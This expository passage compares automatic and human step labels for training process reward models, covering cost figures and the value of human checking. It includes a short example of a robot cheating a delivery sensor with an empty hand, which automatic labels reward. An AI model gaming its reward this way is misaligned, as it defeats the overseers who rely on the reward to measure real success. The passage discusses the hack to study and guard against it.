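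Automatic labels take much less human time. The experts who labelled Who&When spent nearly half an hour on each run. Gadetsky and colleagues trained their reward model in about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for the human-labelled version, so about ten extra processor-hours replaced PRM800K's roughly 800,000 human labels. Labelling steps with continuations takes more computation. The noise-aware study labelled about a million steps with eight continuations each, or roughly eight million in total.

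But labels inferred from verdicts repeat the verdicts' mistakes. If the robot cheats by pressing the delivery sensor with an empty hand, every continuation from that point counts as a success, so a Monte Carlo label gives the press the highest possible score. If success was unlikely beforehand, the press also has a large positive advantage. Running more continuations would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong label.

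A person can catch this. A language model that judges the steps directly might too, because it doesn't rely on the sensor. Human marks help most where such a model is unreliable and the verdict is misleading, or where nobody can restart the episode to test what would have happened otherwise.

People are also needed to check the automatic labels. The noise-aware study could show that its corrections helped only because human labels already existed for the same kind of problem. Someone training a model in a new field could have people mark a few hundred episodes, without seeing a model's suggestions, and measure whether the automatic labels tend to come early or late. This would take far less work than marking the whole training set.
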